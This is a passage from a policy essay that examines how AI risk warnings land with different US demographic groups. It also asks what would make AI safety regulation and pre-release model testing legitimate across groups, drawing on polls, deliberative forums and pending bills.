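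Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, with the aim of finding out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. A simple way to score the answers is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

If 100 people saw a message, and 40 chose it as most compelling and 15 as least compelling, it would score 0.25. Every question produces one "most" and one "least" choice, so the scores balance out around zero. Some theme has to rank last, even if all 18 messages are persuasive or none are.

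The method therefore measures which messages people prefer rather than how well the messages persuade them. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 10%. If respondents could sense the difference, the jobs message would win every time, although the two would be almost equally useful to a campaign. The researchers didn't include a group that saw no messages, measure concern before and after, or check whether anyone took action. People may also be poor judges of what would influence them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

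Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say on any theme. One unpopular message, about a chatbot that made someone doubt reality, lowered the overall result for the mental health theme. A better message about extinction might have raised the result for that theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk performed worst across all demographics, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, while weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers didn't weight the sample by race or discuss results by race, so the test can't show whether Black, Hispanic and White Americans find different warnings compelling.

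Several of the researchers work for organizations that want the public to push for AI regulation. They consider themselves part of the AI safety community, so they are unlikely to have wanted its best-known warning to do poorly. But the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, had already published research that stressed everyday worries.

They also offer some evidence from behavior. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the 2023 extinction statement but rose in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that searches can reflect curiosity about a news story rather than lasting concern.

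Researchers used surveys from five countries to identify two groups as especially easy to mobilize. One is highly educated and mostly in mid-level office jobs, and the other is older and more affluent than average. Following the researchers' advice to approach these groups could widen the class gap in AI activism, because the new supporters would resemble the people already working on AI safety.

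### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of extinction distracts from biased software, lost jobs and other harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, an article that defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial against talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks now. The argument matters for differences between groups because the people most exposed to biased software would lose the most if attention moved elsewhere.

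*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants either read nothing or read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. They then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

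Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This counts against one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations for weak public engagement, that people dismiss the message to defend themselves against reminders of death.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of a reduction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third experiment, which had more participants, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In every group, people considered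 immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

These experiments measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, among volunteers on a paid research website. Hoes and Gilardi don't report the effects by race or income, so an average near zero could hide opposite reactions in different groups. The experiments also tested only what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that extinction warnings could still affect which problems governments, funders and regulators work on. Even if people can worry about both extinction and policing, a legislative committee that holds one AI hearing a year may not have time to cover both.

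It is hard to establish whether that happens. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from real harms. It is at least as plausible that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if extinction warnings did attract investment, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

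Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They concede that the anger could just as well lead to age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about advanced AI.

### From a medical test to a rule

The large effects in Oakland and Los Angeles came from offering a service to one person at a time. A man who agreed to a cholesterol test got his own result that day, and refusing affected mainly him. By contrast, an advocate for AI safety asks people to support a rule that would bind companies and everyone who uses their products. Supporters get no immediate benefit, and if the rule prevents a disaster, they may never know that it did.

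The medical trials also measured whether people accepted care, not whether they became more worried about their health. A good doctor may get a patient to take a test by making it less frightening. Someone warning about AI usually has to make people more worried, or at least persuade them that a distant danger deserves attention now. The skills and messengers that work in medicine may therefore not work for warnings about AI.

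Finally, the Oakland doctors carried out the tests they recommended, so a patient who trusted the doctor had little else to decide, but AI advocates won't enforce the rules they propose. Most Black voters in AIPI's June poll already wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, but far fewer wanted the government to lead on safety standards. If a Black scientist persuaded the rest that the risk was serious, that alone would not give them a reason to trust the agency in charge.

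## What would make AI safety policy legitimate across groups

Black and White voters in the United States disagree more about who should control AI than about whether it needs to be controlled. A safety policy can last despite that disagreement if people who distrust the body in charge still accept its right to decide. None of the main proposals as of December 2026 would fully satisfy people who distrust both the government and AI companies, but some would require less trust than others.

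### Legitimacy, popularity and trust

Political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean people's acceptance that someone has the right to make a decision, which differs from the decision's popularity. Voters on the losing side of an election dislike the result but usually accept that the winner may govern. Parents might welcome a low speed limit outside a school and still object if a local car dealer had the power to set it.

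Legitimacy also differs from trust. A defendant may think a judge is careless and still agree that a court, rather than the victim's family, should decide the sentence. A patient may trust a doctor completely without wanting the doctor to write health laws.

Polls about AI mostly measure popularity and trust. AIPI's question about who should lead on safety standards comes closer to measuring legitimacy, but people could choose whichever side they expected to agree with them. To measure legitimacy, a pollster would have to describe a decision that respondents dislike, such as a regulator blocking a useful model, and ask whether they would accept it. Varying who made the decision would show whose authority each group recognizes.

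The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added process, or "throughput", legitimacy, which depends on whether officials decide openly, competently and without favoritism, and whether they are held accountable for what they do.

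Suppose a federal agency tests a new AI model and delays its release by three months. The delay has input legitimacy if elected representatives gave the agency that power and the public could influence the rules. It has process legitimacy if the agency ran the same tests on every company's models, published its reasons and heard appeals. It has output legitimacy if the delay prevented enough harm to justify its drawbacks.

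Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for giving people little say, and vice versa, but that good procedure can't make up for a lack of both. Corrupt procedure can still discredit an otherwise sound decision. AI regulators will find it hard to rely on results, because nobody can point to a disaster that testing prevented, so they will depend heavily on giving people a say and on fair procedure.

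### Fair procedure and unwelcome decisions

The best-known evidence that procedure matters comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought officials had listened to them and treated them neutrally and politely tended to see those officials as legitimate, even when the outcome went against them. People who saw officials as legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law.

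Tyler relied on people's own accounts, and those who already respected the police may have remembered their encounters as fairer. Later experiments suggest that procedure has a smaller effect than his work implies. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, found that fair procedure helped, but far less than getting the outcome people wanted.

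A fair process may have an even weaker effect for AI. Tyler's respondents had often met the officer or judge in person, while most people will never deal with an AI regulator and will judge it from news reports. A fair process might therefore reduce opposition to an AI rule without eliminating it. Officials could also use a polite hearing to win acceptance for a bad decision.

### The case for acting quickly

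Large majorities already want safeguards. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Few voters of any race want no regulation at all. Legislators regulate medicines and aircraft without first winning over every group, and they have the right to do so because they were elected.

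Until Congress acts, unelected company executives make most of the decisions about advanced AI. A long effort to persuade less concerned groups would prolong that arrangement. If something went badly wrong in the meantime, people with little money would probably find it hardest to recover.

But people can support safeguards in general without supporting every institution that might run them, as Black voters' views of government-led standards show. In the same AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A law passed quickly could create a regulator that many people reject the first time it makes an unpopular decision.

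### The case for sharing the decision

People who write rules tend to focus on the dangers they themselves worry about. For example, the July version of Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Police facial recognition and welfare software, which worry Black people in Britain more than the public as a whole, need far less computing.

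A bill about catastrophes doesn't have to cover those uses, because other laws can. Still, people who see Congress act only on other people's fears have less reason to think of the rules as theirs. They may also know things that legislators don't. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, argue that people disproportionately harmed by AI are well placed to recognize its harms.

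The sponsors of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, published an outline in November 2026 and asked for comments. One of them, Rep. Don Beyer, said they were seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer also invited wider discussion, but people without lobbyists or technical knowledge rarely respond to a legislative outline.

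Deciding who should speak for an affected group is harder. Black voters in AIPI's June poll were evenly divided between government-led and company-led standards, so an advocacy organization that took either side would misrepresent about half of those with an opinion. Choosing ordinary people at random avoids that problem but gives each group only a few seats.

### The case for trustworthiness

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is good only when the person or institution deserves it. She therefore rejects the goal of increasing trust and says institutions should try to be trustworthy and give people the means to check whether they are. A regulator that followed this advice would ask who would notice if it were incompetent or biased, and what those people could do about it, rather than how to make Black voters trust it.

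AI safety policy may be more legitimate across groups if it includes independent checks on whoever tests the systems, disclosure of the results, and redress for people who are harmed. This approach suits groups with good reason to distrust institutions, because it treats the institutions' conduct as the problem.

O'Neill also warns that publishing more information doesn't help people who can't assess it, and that too much auditing can lead professionals to serve the auditors instead of the public. A 200-page safety report might therefore be less useful to most people than one sentence stating that an outside tester found a serious flaw and the company released the model anyway.

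The weakness of this view is that well-designed safeguards may not produce trust. Many people will never hear about them, and some who do won't believe what they hear. Good auditing also can't settle how much risk is acceptable in return for better medicines or cheaper services. That is a question of values, and the public has a stronger claim to help answer it than to help design the tests.

### The public-input constitution of 2023

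In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. A survey company recruited the participants to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but didn't track race, so the results can't show whether Black and White participants wanted different principles.

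The organizers also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably removed more poor people than rich ones, since poorer Americans are less likely to have used AI.

Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. Software then sorted them into two groups by how they had voted, and the organizers scored each statement:

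group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

They kept the highest-scoring statements, which in practice meant those scoring at least 0.723. The formula is stricter than a majority vote, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. About two-thirds of participants were in the larger group. If 95% of that group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.38 and fail.

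The formula protects people who vote alike on many subjects, but not necessarily racial minorities. Suppose Black participants made up 12% of each opinion group, and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported. The statement would score 0.77 (0.88 × 0.88) and pass.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and making answers accessible to people with disabilities more than Anthropic did. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions they tested, such as disability, and did about as well on tests of language and math.

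The organizers didn't measure whether taking part changed anyone's opinion. The exercise did lead Anthropic to make one small change that outsiders can trace to the public's answers. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

### Deliberative polls in 2025

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups and question experts. Researchers compare their opinions before and after. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* explains that researchers use this design because people who volunteer their views are likely to be unrepresentative, and ordinary polls record opinions that people may not have thought through.

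Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law covering software that helps make decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups of 273 and 67. If 12% of the national participants were Black, that would be about 24 people, and their answers would have a margin of error of 20 points. A panel of that size can give members of a group a chance to speak, but it is too small to show what the group as a whole thinks.

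A month later, the lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to riskier uses if users had protections, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it.

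| | Public-input constitution, 2023 | Poll on Colorado's law, October 2025 | Forum on AI agents, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 U.S. adults | 202 from across the U.S. and 52 from Colorado | 503 from the U.S. and India |
| Recruitment | Survey company, with a filter for familiarity with AI | Not described in the lab's summary | Nationally representative samples, according to the lab |
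| Race and class | Matched on income; race not tracked | No breakdown in the lab's summary | No breakdown in the lab's summary |
| Change in opinion | Not measured | Compared with control groups; results not in the lab's summary | Openness to riskier uses with safeguards |
| Decision changed | One principle added for Claude 3 | None named in the lab's summary | None named in the lab's summary |

Deliberation can make people more favorable to AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes an experiment by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues in which participants became more supportive of using AI in decision processes after learning about particular uses. Their earlier worries may have come from a lack of information, but the result also means that whoever writes the briefing materials has considerable influence.

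These exercises covered chatbot behavior, software that judges applicants, and agents that carry out errands. None covered whether companies should build or release advanced AI, so they provide little evidence about how different groups would divide on that larger question.

### Delay and decoration

Skeptics object that powerful organizations can use participation for their own ends. Opponents of a rule can delay it by demanding another round of consultation. A company that has already made its main decisions can hold a forum on a minor question and present the result as public approval. The forum on AI agents shows how this could happen, though not that it did. It covered how agents should be developed and deployed, and executives from Cohere and Meta praised it without naming anything their companies would do differently.

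Public bodies may not make better use of the advice. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

Organizers can prevent much of this by making commitments in advance. A fixed deadline limits delay. To keep participation from being merely symbolic, organizers can name the decision at stake, publish a breakdown of participants by race and income, and require the decision-maker to answer each recommendation in writing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a citizens' panel could spend part of that time discussing how much risk is acceptable without delaying them.

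Companies will take part in making AI safety policy whether or not the public is invited, so leaving the public out doesn't mean neutral officials decide alone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts how Politico revealed in October 2026 that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers its own draft of an AI safety bill.

### Who should test AI before release

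Congress has not yet decided who must test advanced AI before companies release it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes a California law and a voluntary agreement with the White House.

| Proposal or rule | Who tests or checks | Other features |
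|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
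| California's SB 53, in force | The company itself | Company must publish its safety protocols and risk evaluations |
| White House accord | An outside auditor that the company hires | Voluntary |

#### A government agency

A government tester can demand access to a model and doesn't depend on fees from the company that made it. Private testing would require building an industry from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing. It cautions that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

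Recent events give people who distrust the Trump administration specific reasons to doubt such an agency. The federal testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

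Moving the testing to another department wouldn't solve this. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have given it to the Energy Department (Axios, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, 2025), but the president appoints the energy secretary too. Congress could do more to reassure skeptics by requiring the testing agency to publish its results and record its contacts with the White House, and by letting outsiders challenge its decisions in court.

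#### The company itself

Companies know their own models best and can test them throughout development. People who mainly fear political interference may prefer to leave testing to them. SB 53 also leaves testing to companies but adds outside pressure. According to the California State Senate, companies must disclose their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties.

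People who distrust companies will notice that the company still chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing. Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself. Schiff (2026) makes a similar point in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, recalling that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves. To satisfy these critics, outsiders would have to repeat at least some of the tests, and the company would then no longer be assessing itself.

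#### An independent body

Testing by independent experts seems the obvious compromise, and Gallup found more support for it than for rules made by the government. But the testers' independence depends on who chooses and pays them. Under the White House accord, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) are to hire their own auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic's draft bill would also let companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

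An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce that problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, but few qualified testers are available, and it is much harder to measure whether a model is dangerous than to measure a factory's pollution.

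An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act called for twice-yearly audits by licensed organizations, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. A company could release several models between two audits, so these audits can't replace testing before each release.

#### What each tester would need

| | Government agency | Company | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy people who distrust the government | Published results, distance from the White House and appeals to a court | Limits on officials' power to interfere | Testers whom officials can't dismiss for an unwelcome finding |
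| To satisfy people who distrust companies | Enough staff and access to run its own tests | Outsiders who repeat the tests, and penalties for hiding results | Testers whom companies neither choose nor pay directly |
| To satisfy people who distrust both | Outside experts who can see the evidence and publish their disagreement | Probably nothing short of handing over the tests | Random assignment, a central fund and published findings |

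These requirements are inferences from people's reasons for distrust, and no pollster seems to have asked the public about them. An independent body with random assignment and central funding comes closest to meeting them all. The government would still have to license the testers, so some trust would still be necessary.

The right tester also isn't enough if nobody has to act on its findings. Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise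 the draft.

All three bills in Congress give the government the power to block a model, whoever tests it. Someone who distrusts the administration could accept the tester and still reject the decision. Congress could reduce that problem by making testers publish their main findings, without dangerous technical details, when they send them to the Commerce Department. It could also make the department explain in writing any decision that goes against those findings. A voter who distrusts both the department and the company would then only have to trust a journalist, a rival company or a court to object if either ignored a warning.
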